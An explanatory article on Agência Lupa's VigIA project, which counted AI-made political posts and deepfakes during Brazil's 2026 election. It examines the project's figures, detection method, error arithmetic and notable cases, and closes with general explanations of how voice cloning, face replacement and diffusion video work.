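# Agência Lupa's count of AI-made political posts in Brazil's 2026 election

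## The 2026 election, Agência Lupa and what the study found

VigIA was a project by the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Agência Lupa to track political posts made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) during Brazil's 2026 general election. Lupa ran it with Recod.ai, a laboratory at the University of Campinas, and published the final results in November 2026. The name is a pun on *vigia*, Portuguese for "watchman", and IA, the Portuguese abbreviation for AI.

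Lupa counted 2,563 AI-made political posts between August and October. Nearly 45% (roughly 1,150) were deepfakes, in which a real person seems to say or do something that never happened, and 57% (roughly 1,460) had no label telling viewers about the AI. Some deepfakes also lacked a label. Many of the posts came from the official accounts of candidates and parties. Deepfakes rose sharply in the runoff, the second round of voting, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Election Flooded With AI Fakes* (2026).

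Lupa published partial results during the campaign. One release, covering 16 to 26 August, contained 282 AI posts, according to Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026). By the start of October the total had reached 920, 554 of them deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) gives a total of 1,423 on 24 October, the day before the runoff, with 54% unlabelled.

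The unlabelled share moved little between the eve of the runoff and the final report. The deepfake share fell from 60% at the start of October to under 45% at the end. The sharp rise in the runoff is best read as a rise in the number of deepfakes, while other kinds of AI posts grew even faster.

In the August release, Lupa identified at least 37 AI posts on candidates' official accounts, none of which disclosed the use of AI. Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, told Agência Brasil that the lack of anonymity stood out, because candidates and parties had published this material under their own names despite their duty to inform voters. Ordinary users, however, posted a large part of the 920 items that Lupa had counted by early October, according to Agência Brasil's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026).

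### What Lupa counted

Lupa counted AI posts, meaning political posts in which it confirmed the use of AI, whether or not they deceive anyone. Obvious jokes and convincing forgeries each count as one post, so the total of 2,563 is larger than the number of fakes that could have fooled a voter.

The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a separate monitoring project by Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, examined 413 AI-made political items from 1 January to 16 August 2026. It classified 250 of them, about 60%, as satire meant to ridicule a politician, as Balduino (2026) reported in *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório*. The share in Lupa's collection may well differ, because Lupa gathered its posts separately and in a later period.

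A deepfake is a video, still image or voice recording, made or altered with AI, in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The typical example from this campaign is the false endorsement, in which a real person appears to back a candidate. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), an article by a Mexican fact-checking outlet, called this the most frequent use of AI in the race and said such deepfakes had millions of views.

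Other synthetic content covers the remaining AI posts, such as those with invented characters, scenes or backgrounds. Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, reports that both political camps used deepfakes of real journalists and AI avatars of invented political analysts. The avatars count as other synthetic content rather than deepfakes because they don't imitate a real person. They can still mislead, since a viewer may take an invented analyst for an independent expert.

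An AI label is a visible notice that a post was made or altered with AI. In guidance on a TSE website, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes labels that help users recognise photorealistic content made with its own AI tools. Under the same guidance, whoever is responsible for campaign material must disclose the use of AI in an explicit, prominent and accessible notice.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes and enforces the rules on campaigning. It bans deepfakes in campaign material, and in March 2026 it approved restrictions on using AI to alter the image or voice of candidates and other public figures. It also requires labels for AI use in electoral propaganda, the legal term for campaign material that seeks votes.

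### The election

Brazilians voted on 4 October 2026 for a president, state governors, two-thirds of the Senate, the whole Chamber of Deputies and the state legislatures. More than 158 million people were eligible to vote, according to ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, in its guide to AI for journalists covering elections. A candidate for president or governor needs more than half of the valid votes to win in the first round. Otherwise, the two leading candidates meet in a runoff, which in 2026 fell on 25 October.

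Lupa's count starts on 16 August, the day the official campaign opened. It leaves out anything that circulated earlier in the year, including nearly all of the 413 items in the Observatório's collection. AI use in Brazilian politics across 2026 was therefore larger than Lupa's total, by an unknown amount.

The two main candidates for president were Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party (PT), the sitting president, and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro of the right-wing Liberal Party (PL). Flávio is a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, whom Lula beat in 2022. The two candidates were the main targets of the AI posts in the interim release that Caniato (2026) described in *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno*. In the August release, Lula appeared 115 times and Flávio Bolsonaro 56.

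Lula won the runoff. The PL accepted the result, but its candidate, Bolsonaro, refused to concede and said he would seek to have the runoff annulled because a Supreme Court justice had kept polling stations open for two extra hours after reports of public transport failures. A document that spread on social media attributed 1.8 million votes to the extension, but official data show only 34,393 votes after 5 p.m., as Girotto (2026) reported in *Relatório aponta fraude nas eleições, mas distorce dados do TSE*.

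### Agência Lupa

Tardáguila, a journalist, founded Lupa ("magnifying glass") in 2015 and still works there as manager of innovation and training. It began as a fact-checking news agency and has since expanded into education. Its journalists check politicians' claims and verify material that circulates online, while its education staff run workshops and training for schools, universities and companies. Lupa had more than 30 staff, according to *Enfrentando deepfakes* (Leal, 2025), a presentation by its executive director.

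Lupa also publishes research under the name Observatório Lupa. A survey of disinformation in Brazil that it released in February 2026 found that fake content created with AI rose by 308% from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The two sets of figures do not form a single series, because that survey covered fakes and VigIA also included harmless AI posts.

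The fullest public account of Lupa's finances and working methods is in its late 2023 application to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). The IFCN, part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, maintains a code of principles for fact-checkers and has outside assessors examine those who sign it. In the application, Lupa described itself as a private company with no parent organisation. Its main income came from funds and grants, media-literacy projects and special content projects. It also sold consultancy to private companies and had an agreement with Meta to check posts on Meta's platforms. Lupa's institutional page from that year gives one example of a corporate partnership, a project with the drug company Takeda against disinformation about dengue.

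Lupa stated in the same application that it took no money from the Brazilian state, politicians or parties. The statement also covers the TSE, since the court is part of the state. The assessor, Fontoura (2023), accepted the statement and judged Lupa fully compliant with the code.

The relationship with Meta is the most relevant of these to VigIA. In the August release Lupa recorded 202 occurrences on Facebook and 62 on Instagram, far more than one would expect from an organisation trying to protect a paying partner. A more plausible bias is that fact-checkers who work regularly with Meta's systems may know those platforms better and find more there, in which case the high Facebook figure would partly reflect where Lupa looked.

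Lupa's dependence on Meta's money is harder to judge. Respondents to a worldwide survey for IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) received an average of 34.3% of their 2025 revenue from Meta's programme and 46.2% from grants. Meta's share had been 45.5% before the company announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States, according to IFCN's summary of the survey. Lupa's proportions may be quite different. Still, the trend pushes fact-checkers towards grants, and an organisation that relies on grants has some interest in showing that the problem it studies is large. This is a reason to look closely at how Lupa counted, but it is not evidence that the count is inflated.

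Political bias is the other obvious worry, since Lula appeared about twice as often as Bolsonaro in the August release and Lupa described Lula as the main victim of AI fakes. Lupa has safeguards on paper. It has followed the IFCN code since 2016, every employee signs a pledge of non-partisanship, and at least two people review each fact-check before publication. Fontoura looked at checks of politicians from different sides and found that Lupa applied the same standards to them. That assessment predates VigIA by almost three years, so it is evidence about Lupa's general habits but not about this count. In the Observatório's separate collection, Bolsonaro and the PL ranked first in the misuse of AI, which fits with Lula being the more frequent target and gives Lupa's count some outside support.

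According to Fontoura, Lupa's staff normally choose what to check by weighing who made a claim, what the claim was and how much attention it attracted. Those criteria suit a newsroom that can publish only a few checks a day and wants to focus on claims that matter. But they would work badly as a sampling method for a count of AI-made posts, because they favour famous people and viral posts. A count based on them would be a poor guide to the many posts that few people saw.

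## How Lupa collected, tested and classified the posts

Each post in Lupa's total was first found and logged as suspicious. Lupa and Recod.ai then ran it through three detectors, programs that estimate whether AI produced or altered an image, video or recording. Researchers assessed the results and decided whether to count the post. For each confirmed AI post, they recorded its type, author and purpose, the people it showed, and whether it had an AI label. Beatriz Farrugia was the researcher responsible for the report, according to Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*.

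### Finding suspicious posts

Someone at Lupa had to come across a post before anyone could test it. For example, the post might be a Facebook video in which a deepfake of a well-known television journalist announces false news about a candidate. Imitations of journalists were among the most common deepfakes in the collection.

Lupa gathered its material from social networks and messaging apps, according to Correio do Brasil's *IA é usada sem identificação em contas oficiais de candidatos* (2026). The article gives no search terms or list of monitored accounts. Those details would matter, because each way of finding posts favours different material:

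- **Keyword searches** find posts with a candidate's name in the caption. They can miss a video in which the name is only spoken.
- **Monitored accounts** give good coverage of the accounts on the list and none of the others. If the list consists mostly of candidates, official accounts will make up a larger share of the results.
- **Reader tips** tend to bring in posts that alarmed or angered someone, often after they had already spread widely. Organised supporters of one candidate could also send in many tips about the other side.
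- **Messaging apps** are partly open. A researcher can join public groups and channels, but sees a private message only if someone in the conversation passes it on.

In a separate project on health disinformation, Recod.ai mapped 119 public Telegram channels and groups and built a database of about 4 million posts from 2020 to 2025, according to *IA contra fake news* (2026), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The laboratory also saw several WhatsApp groups move to Telegram because Telegram was less closely monitored. Outsiders cannot build a comparable database of private WhatsApp conversations.

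Very little of Lupa's early material seems to have come from messaging apps. If Lupa recorded each post on one platform only, just 18 of the 282 AI posts in the August release came from outside Facebook and Instagram.

Other researchers had already run into this problem. Before Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, and NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, tested several ways of finding electoral deepfakes. They struggled to collect data and to detect AI material consistently on social networks and messaging apps, according to DFRLab's *The challenges of identifying deepfakes ahead of the 2024 Brazil election* (2024).

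### How many posts passed each stage

Two interim releases show how many suspicious posts became confirmed AI posts. The second period includes the first.

| Period in 2026 | Logged as suspicious | Examined | Confirmed as AI posts | Confirmed share of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–26 August | 314 | 314 | 282 | 90% |
| 16 August–28 September | 1,941 | 972 | 920 | 95% |

By 28 September Lupa had examined only half of the posts it had logged, leaving 969 unexamined. If 95% of those were also AI-made, the logged posts included about 1,840 AI posts, twice the published figure. This backlog makes it risky to read the successive totals as a trend.

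The confirmation rate rose after August. Lupa confirmed 638 of the 658 posts it examined later, or 97% (the second row minus the first). Its staff may have become better at spotting AI posts, or they may have examined the obvious cases first. If the obvious cases came first, the backlog would have contained a larger share of doubtful posts, and the estimate of 1,840 would be too high.

To reach the final total of 2,563 at the September confirmation rate, Lupa would have had to examine about 2,700 posts.

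It is also unclear whether Lupa counted a video once or each time an account uploaded it, because Bezerra uses the Portuguese words for "items of content" and "publications" interchangeably. Popular videos spread through many accounts, so counting uploads would give a much larger total than counting separate videos.

### Three detectors and a human decision

Recod.ai stands for Reasoning for Complex Data. Its coordinator, the computer scientist Anderson Rocha, says in *Disinformation Detection* (2025), a conference presentation, that it has about 350 collaborators worldwide. The laboratory had helped Lupa with individual fact-checks before the campaign, and in April 2026 it was planning a formal partnership with Lupa for the election.

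The laboratory has at least three relevant tools of its own, which Pesquisa FAPESP describes:

- **FakeScope** identifies AI-made images and explains its verdict. Its developers trained it on large sets of real and AI-made images, with notes on visual clues such as lighting, texture and edges.
- **Pixel-Inconsistency** looks for areas of an image or video whose pixels do not match the rest.
- **Deepfake Detection System** analyses the faces of well-known people in videos for signs of manipulation.

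These may be the three detectors that VigIA used, but Bezerra does not name them, and Lupa could have chosen other products.

A case from March 2026 shows how the laboratory works when it has time. Journalists at the news agency AFP wanted to know whether a video of an explosion in the Israeli port of Haifa was real, so they sent it to the laboratory through Witness, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Mateus de Padua Vicente, a doctoral student, checked it frame by frame because the tool could analyse only still images. He concluded that the video was probably fake because the smoke trail looked too smooth, the buildings behind it were blurred and the light on the smoke did not match the position of the sun.

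Another video appeared to show Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, suggesting that he planned to criminalise Hezbollah. Deepfake Detection System picked up unnatural facial movements, distortions in the background and a watch that changed model during the clip. FakeScope picked up a distorted flag and problems at the edges of the image. Using more than one tool helped here because they picked up different flaws.

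Recod.ai received 20 suspicious videos in all of 2025, whereas VigIA examined 972 images and videos in about six weeks, or 22 a day. Most of those 972 probably received a much quicker inspection than the Haifa video.

Bezerra gives no rule, such as a majority vote, for how the researchers decided when the three tools disagreed. Human judgement has advantages, since a researcher can look for the original footage, notice a watermark left by an AI tool or check whether a speech took place, but it is harder for outsiders to reproduce than a fixed rule.

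Of the 920 AI posts Lupa had confirmed by 28 September, 371 had an AI label, which must have made the decision easy. A publisher has little reason to label genuine footage as AI, so wrongly confirmed posts are most likely to be among the other 549.

### Why detectors miss AI posts

Most detectors are AI models trained on many real and artificial examples to pick up statistical differences between the two. The detector gives each new image a score, and the user chooses the score above which an image counts as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI-made images but also flags more real ones by mistake.

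The differences are often tiny patterns in the pixels, too faint for a person to see. Social networks compress images and videos, which discards much of this detail. People then download the clip, crop it, add captions and upload it again, and each round removes more of it. A detector that does well on clean files in a laboratory can therefore do badly on the same files after they have spread online.

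Short clips contain fewer frames to examine, and perhaps only one or two show the face clearly. If someone changes three seconds of a one-minute speech, only 5% of the frames are false, so a detector that averages its score over the whole clip may rate it as genuine. If the forger replaces only the voice, every frame is real and a tool that analyses only images can't detect the change. Human listeners also fail to recognise cloned voices 27% of the time, according to a University College London study cited in Coding Rights' *Disassembling the Machine*, a guide for people taking part in Brazil's public debate in 2026.

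According to the same guide, detectors perform well on public figures with a large online presence and poorly on people with little. Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro have thousands of hours of genuine footage for comparison. Most of Brazil's nearly 21,000 candidates have far less, so deepfakes of local politicians are more likely to go unconfirmed. The count would therefore overstate the presidential race's share of AI-made posts.

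Before the campaign began, Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, identified at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images from February to June 2026. Detection tools frequently failed to recognise them. These findings come from OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election*, an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents. The summary gives no failure rate, and 40 viral items are too few and too unusual to establish one for AI posts in general. The researchers must have had other evidence that the items were AI-made to know that the detectors were wrong. Given these failures, it makes sense that VigIA left the final decision to people.

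Even specialists cannot always tell which technique a forger used. When altered videos of a television news programme reversed the results of a presidential poll, Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that deepfake technology might have been used, but that only a more detailed analysis could establish this. Rocha thought the important thing was to know that the videos were fake. That is enough for a fact-check, but VigIA also had to determine whether AI was used, because a fake made with ordinary editing software does not belong in a count of AI posts.

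### How errors change the total

Detection errors could distort the count of AI-made posts. Suppose Lupa logs 1,000 suspicious posts, of which 900 are AI-made, and a detector catches 85% of the AI-made posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 775 posts, 125 fewer than the true number. These rates are assumptions, since VigIA's actual error rates are unknown.

The detector finds 765 of the 900 AI-made posts and misses 135. It also wrongly flags 10 of the 100 other posts, so the count comes to 775. Only about 1% of the counted posts are wrongly flagged, but the total is 125 too low.

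False alarms are rare in this example because almost every post is AI-made, which leaves few genuine posts to flag. The same detector would do much worse on ordinary political posts. If only 20 of 1,000 were AI-made, it would catch 17 of them and wrongly flag 98 genuine posts, so about 85% of the posts it flagged would be genuine. Lupa avoided this problem by having people pick out suspicious posts first, but its total therefore depends heavily on what those people noticed.

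With three detectors, the result also depends on how Lupa combined them. The table below uses the first example, in which 900 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, and assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently.

| A post counts as AI-made if | AI-made posts found | Genuine posts wrongly counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three detectors flag it | 553 | 0 | 553 |
| at least two flag it | 845 | 3 | 848 |
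| at least one flags it | 897 | 27 | 924 |

The strictest rule gives a total 40% lower than the loosest one for the same posts and detectors. In practice the gap would be smaller, because detectors trained on similar material tend to fail on the same clips.

Lupa confirmed 95% of the posts it collected as AI-made, but a single detector with the assumed rates could confirm at most 85%, even if every post were AI-made. Lupa's combination of three tools, visible labels and human judgement must therefore have been more sensitive than that detector, or had a lower threshold for classifying a post as AI-made. Outsiders cannot tell how much each difference contributed without an independent check of a sample of the confirmed posts.

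Missed posts also affect the share without a label, because AI posts are easier to miss when they are unlabelled. If the researchers missed 15% of the unlabelled AI posts they examined and none of the labelled ones, the true unlabelled share of the AI posts they examined would be about 61%, compared with the 57% that Lupa published. The published figure would then slightly understate how often people left AI posts unlabelled.

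### Sorting the confirmed posts

Once the researchers had confirmed the false news video, they sorted it under five headings.

Lupa classified each post first by type. A video with a news presenter, for example, is a deepfake if the presenter is a real journalist, and other synthetic content if AI invented the presenter. Detectors cannot make this distinction alone, because someone has to recognise the presenter and establish that the scene never took place.

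Lupa also classified the posts by author, separating official accounts from ordinary users and unknown profiles. These categories seem to shift between results. Lupa attributed 525 deepfakes to "ordinary users", but ordinary users published only 47% of all 920 AI posts, or about 432. The deepfake figure must therefore also include unknown profiles. Bezerra supports this reading by noting that the group of 525 includes anonymous accounts.

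The researchers also recorded whether each post had an AI label. The fourth heading was purpose, with categories such as promoting a candidate, attacking someone, and humour or satire. These three shares add up to about 95%, which suggests that the researchers gave each post one main purpose. Some posts are hard to classify this way, since a mocking video of a candidate can be both satire and an attack. Researchers often test such judgements by having two people sort the same posts separately and measuring how often they agree. Bezerra reports no such measure, so the figures for purpose deserve less confidence than those for labels, which anyone can check by looking at the posts.

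The last heading was the person shown. One post can show several people, so the totals for individual politicians may overlap.

### The missing denominator

Estimating what share of political posts in the campaign used AI requires either the total number of political posts or a random sample of them, in which every post has a known chance of selection. If 30 posts in a random sample of 1,000 used AI, the estimated share across all posts would be about 3%, with a margin of error that can be calculated.

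Lupa started with posts that already looked suspicious, so the 95% confirmation rate describes only how often those suspicions were right. The percentages in the final report also describe only the posts Lupa found, so the deepfake share among all AI posts in the campaign could be higher or lower.

Other counts from 2026 show that the total depends heavily on the method. The study with FAAP looked for viral items and found at least 40 in five months. The Observatório's 413 items covered the seven and a half months before the official campaign. VigIA then confirmed 920 in six weeks. Part of the increase surely came from the start of the official campaign, and part from differences in what each project looked for and how many people were looking.

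Lupa's total almost certainly misses a large number of AI posts. *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis* (Bortolon, 2026) describes a single network of "AI farms", accounts that use AI to produce political content in bulk. By late September, the network had 255 profiles, more than 1,000 posts and 58 million views. It promoted the Bolsonaro family and attacked the Supreme Court. Lupa had confirmed 920 AI posts nationwide at about the same time, fewer than this one network had published. Some of the network's posts may fall outside Lupa's dates or its definition of an AI post, so this is only a rough comparison.

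Researchers could use two overlapping collections to estimate how many AI posts both missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 900 AI posts, another independently finds 400, and 90 appear on both lists. The first team found 90 of the second team's 400 posts, or 22.5%. If it found the same share of all AI posts, there were about 4,000 in total. The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams are likely to find the most popular posts. Lupa and the Observatório cannot compare their lists in this way, since one collection ended on the day the other began. Lupa's list and the posts in Bortolon's network would be a better pair, although the network covers only one political camp and the estimate would still exclude private messages.

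### Was the election "flooded"?

The Rio Times used the headline "Brazil's Election Flooded With AI Fakes" for the final results. In October, Caniato had already used the word *enxurrada* (torrent or flood) for the interim figures. The word suggests that AI material made up a large part of what voters saw.

Lupa's count does not support that claim. The 2,563 posts average about 33 a day from the start of the campaign to the end of October, in a country with more than 158 million eligible voters. If each of the nearly 21,000 candidates had posted just once a day, they would have published about 920,000 posts by 28 September. By then, Lupa had confirmed about 225 AI posts on official accounts, or roughly one for every 4,000 of those posts. Lupa probably did not check every candidate's account, so the real share could be many times higher and still be small.

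Lupa's count is a minimum, so it does not rule out a flood of AI-made posts either. The number of posts is a poor measure of exposure, since one video can reach more people than a thousand others combined. Caniato's article describes the more than 900 items as having gone viral, but none of VigIA's five headings records how many people saw a post. The AI farms' 58 million views are better evidence of wide exposure than Lupa's total, although one person can account for many views.

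"AI fakes" is misleading as well, because the total also includes labelled posts and obvious jokes.

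## What the AI posts showed and how such material is made

Bezerra reported that of the 920 AI posts Lupa had confirmed by 28 September, 414 (45%) promoted a candidacy, about a quarter attacked a candidate or someone else, and a similar share were humour or satire. These posts come from the first-round campaign and make up only 36% of the final total. The mix may have changed in the runoff, when the presidential race had narrowed to two candidates.

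A post that promotes a candidate can still deceive people, for example by faking a celebrity endorsement. Lupa classified 554 of the 920 posts as deepfakes, but only 506 posts had a purpose other than promotion, so at least 48 promotional posts were deepfakes. The real number is probably much higher, because it is unlikely that every attack and joke imitated a real person.

Satire was far more common in the Observatório's collection from before the official campaign, at about 60%, according to Balduino. Timing may explain part of the gap, since candidates had less reason to publish promotional material before August. Lupa's researchers may also have classified some posts that ridiculed a politician as attacks. Attacks and satire together make up about half of Lupa's collection, which is much closer to the Observatório's figure.

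### Who appeared in the posts

The presidential race accounted for most of the posts. Lula appeared in 41% of them and Flávio Bolsonaro in 21%, almost the same shares as in the August release. The table uses Bezerra's percentages, on the assumption that each post had one main purpose. Each upper limit is the share left after subtracting the known categories.

| | Lula | Flávio Bolsonaro |
|---|---|---|
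| AI posts showing him | 379 | 190 |
| Humour or satire | 39% (about 148) | 28% (about 53) |
| Attacks on his candidacy | 34% (about 129) | at most 32% (about 61) |
| Support for his candidacy | at most 27% (about 102) | 40% (about 76) |

Only about a third of the posts showing Lula attacked his candidacy. Posts may also show a sitting president because a candidate for state deputy wants to appear beside him, or because people joking about the news need a face that everyone recognises. A post can attack a politician without showing him. One widely shared image from October, described below, criticised Lula's party by showing an invented street cleaner.

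Lupa's description of Lula as the main victim of AI fakes still fits these numbers. He was the target of about 129 attacks, at least twice as many as Bolsonaro. The satire is harder to interpret because a joke about a candidate may be affectionate or cruel. If all the satire about Lula were hostile, the hostile share of his posts would rise from 34% to 73%.

The two candidates appeared in at most 239 of the 414 promotional posts, a figure that includes every post featuring them that could have been promotional. The other 175 or more presumably supported candidates for governor, the Senate and the legislatures.

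### Where the posts appeared

Facebook accounted for 72% of the AI posts in the August release and Instagram for 22%. These shares cover only the first 11 days of the campaign and are a poor guide to where AI posts reached the most people. The cases that journalists documented in most detail spread mainly on Instagram, TikTok and X.

### False news and false endorsements

Deepfakes of newsreaders, which were common in Lupa's collection, were already circulating before this election. In the 2022 campaign, a video appeared to show Renata Vasconcellos, a presenter of TV Globo's evening news programme *Jornal Nacional*, reading the results of a presidential poll by the pollster Ipec, but with the order of the candidates reversed. Whoever made the video imitated the programme's graphics and matched Vasconcellos's lip movements to false speech. It spread through social networks and messaging apps,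 though viewers could expose it by looking up the real poll.

A false endorsement is harder to check because there is no published result to compare it with. The celebrity has to deny it, or someone has to find the original footage, and by then many people may have seen the video.

AI was only one source of false material in the campaign. Voters also saw real videos shown out of context, forged headlines and betting odds presented as opinion polls, according to *IA, religión y apuestas* (2026), an article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria.

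### The woman beside Flávio Bolsonaro

In one video, an AI-generated woman waves beside Flávio Bolsonaro on top of a sound truck in Salvador. The person behind her Instagram or TikTok account inserted her into footage of several rallies, and the account gained more than 500,000 followers, according to *Perfis usam mulheres de IA em campanha por Flávio Bolsonaro e Lula*, a BBC News Brasil investigation (Toledo, 2026). The account also advertised live broadcasts and sexual videos.

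Other clips show what may be the same character dancing beside Bolsonaro. These clips had millions of views, according to *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (2026), an article in the online newsletter Panamerican Dispatch.

Guga Figueiredo, an influencer, exposed the account's manipulated videos in the week before the runoff. Comparing such videos with the original recordings shows how they are made and proves they are fake without the need for a detector. In one scene, an AI-made woman replaces Nikolas Ferreira, a federal deputy from Bolsonaro's party. In another, an AI character replaces Cristina Graeml, who ran unsuccessfully for the Senate in Paraná.

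BBC News Brasil found 37 Instagram and TikTok profiles with AI-made women who supported presidential candidates. Most of the material featured Bolsonaro, but some profiles backed Lula. Most of the accounts did not label their content as AI-made. The 37 profiles had about 7 million followers in total, although one person may follow several. The BBC counted 504,105 interactions, nearly all of them likes.

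Whoever ran these accounts may have been motivated more by money than by politics. Some accounts sent their followers to OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, or to Telegram channels selling pornography. Several profiles followed one another and linked to the same Telegram channel, which suggests one person or group ran more than one of them. Toledo could not identify the owners.

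Similar businesses exist elsewhere. The magazine Wired reported on a fake nurse who supported Donald Trump and sold adult images. Her creator, a medical student in India, said he earned a few thousand dollars a month. In Germany, the fact-checkers at CORRECTIV found 190 profiles that used 22 AI characters to promote the far-right party AfD or other right-wing positions. The profiles also sent users to paid erotic sites.

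The rally videos are difficult to classify. The woman is an invented character, which would make them other synthetic content. But Bolsonaro is real and appears to share a stage with her, so a researcher could reasonably call them deepfakes.

### Dona Maria and the street cleaner

Dona Maria is an AI-made character, an elderly Black woman who complains about the Workers' Party and the left. Daniel Cristiano, a digital creator who supports Bolsonaro, invented her. Panamerican Dispatch reported that by April 2026 one Dona Maria account had 730,000 followers on Instagram, and another had 261,100 followers and 2 million likes on TikTok. In one video she presents herself as a voice for poor Brazilians whom television ignores.

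Rafaela Ferreira, a researcher at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society, told the newsletter that the character's design encourages working-class viewers to identify with her, and that her age makes her seem wise. This is a plausible reading of the creator's choices, but it does not show that viewers trusted the character. The invented political analysts that Capoccia found on both sides instead claim authority by posing as experts.

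Dona Maria's TikTok profile openly described itself as AI-generated. TikTok and Instagram deleted her accounts after the Workers' Party complained to the TSE, and Cristiano immediately opened new ones. Days before the runoff, the newsletter's search found only two small TikTok accounts reposting the videos. Her largest audience therefore came before Lupa began counting in August.

One image reached a comparable audience during the runoff. On 13 October Eduarda Campopiano, a right-wing politician who had just won a state assembly seat, posted a picture on X of a Black woman cleaning a street in São Paulo. Workers' Party supporters had held a large protest there three days earlier. Campopiano wrote that the party claimed to defend workers but left them to clean up its dirt.

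The protesters' graffiti was real, but AI had added the woman, as Ferreira explained to the newsletter Panamerican Dispatch. The post had no AI label and received 2 million views. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so considerably fewer people may have seen it. Panamerican Dispatch calls the image a deepfake, but under Lupa's definition it is other synthetic content.

The image is harder to rebut than a completely false scene because it mixes truth and invention. A fact-checker who calls it fake has to explain that the graffiti existed, and Campopiano's supporters can reply that someone did have to clean it up.

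### Openly artificial material

Some AI posts imitate real people but are unlikely to fool anyone. Orr Bueno (2026) reported in *'Digital Armies' and Disinformation* that an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro addressed a rally for his son in São Paulo in July 2026. The former president was under house arrest for attempting a coup, so many in the crowd must have known that he was not speaking to them live. The avatar still fits Lupa's definition of a deepfake, although the rally took place before the count began.

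Satirical posts often go further from reality. AI videos and images turned the candidates into superheroes, according to *La inteligencia artificial invade la campaña en Brasil y genera alertas* (2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper El Día. Viewers can tell that such scenes are invented without a fact-checker's help.

Politicians also use the technique on themselves. During the 2024 municipal elections, Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, posted a clearly manipulated video of himself dancing. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024) describes the video as a kind of self-parody.

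Most of the named cases from 2026 helped Flávio Bolsonaro or attacked the left, partly because Panamerican Dispatch set out to cover pro-Bolsonaro deepfakes. But the BBC looked at both sides and also found more material featuring Bolsonaro among the AI-made women, and the Observatório ranked him and his party first in the misuse of AI. Lula's supporters used AI too, but the evidence so far suggests they used it less often in these formats.

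### How voice cloning works

In *desmontando a maquina*, Coding Rights identifies three main types of election deepfake: videos, cloned voices and still images, including fake nudes. Forgers often combine more than one technique to make them.

A voice-cloning program starts with a recording of the person whose voice it will copy. It converts the recording into a list of numbers that represents features of the voice, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The developers have already trained the program on speech by thousands of other people, so it can predict how a sentence would sound in a voice with those features. The user types a script, and the program generates audio of it in the copied voice.

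In a variation called voice conversion, the user speaks the script, and the program replaces the voice but keeps the words, pauses and emotion. The result can sound more natural than speech generated from typed text because the timing comes from a person.

The resulting audio may circulate alone as a voice message, supposedly a private recording of a candidate. In a campaign, it is more often the soundtrack of a video.

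### How face replacement and lip synchronisation work

Face replacement puts one person's face on another person's body. Suppose a forger wants to put a politician's face on an actor. The traditional method uses many pictures of both and a neural network with three parts:

1. An **encoder** compresses each picture of a face into a short code. It handles both people, so the code mainly represents things they can share, such as expression, head angle and lighting.
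2. The **actor's decoder** rebuilds the actor's face from the code.
3. The **politician's decoder** does the same for the politician.

During training, the program adjusts all three parts until the rebuilt faces resemble the originals. The forger then runs each frame of the actor through the encoder, followed by the politician's decoder. The output has the politician's face with the actor's expression.

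Newer programs come trained on a large collection of faces and can work from a single photograph. Face replacement suits videos in which the body does something the real person never did, such as dancing.

Lip synchronisation changes much less. The forger starts with genuine footage of a person, such as a newsreader, and adds a cloned voice. In each frame, the program replaces the area around the mouth with lips that fit the sound, closed for "p", "b" and "m" and open for "a". The eyes, gestures and studio remain real, which makes the technique well suited to false news reports and endorsements.

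### How AI generates images and video

Most current image and video generators use a method known as diffusion. In training, the developers take a real clip and mix it with random noise, like the static on an old television:

noisy clip = √a × original clip + √(1 − a) × noise

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. The clip is almost clean when *a* is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when it is close to 0. The program is trained on huge numbers of clips at different noise levels, together with their descriptions, to estimate the noise so that it can remove it.

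To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. If the user asks for an elderly woman speaking in a kitchen, each step brings the picture closer to that description. The program processes the frames together so that her clothes and the room don't change from moment to moment.

A user can also start from a photograph. This helps keep an invented character's face the same from one video to the next, which matters for an account built around one character, such as Dona Maria.

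The same method can edit real footage. The user marks a person in the scene, and the program fills the marked area with someone else, leaving the surroundings mostly unchanged. This is the most likely explanation for the woman who took Nikolas Ferreira's place. The street cleaner's creator could have added her to a real photograph of São Paulo in a similar way, or generated the whole picture.

| Technique | What the user supplies | Typical campaign post |
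|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | a recording and a script | a false private recording |
| Face replacement | a video of one person and pictures of another | a politician dancing |
| Lip synchronisation | real footage and new speech | a false news report or endorsement |
| Video generation | a description, sometimes with a photograph | an invented analyst or a superhero |
| AI editing | real footage or a photograph, and a description of the change | an invented supporter at a rally |

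### What had changed by 2026

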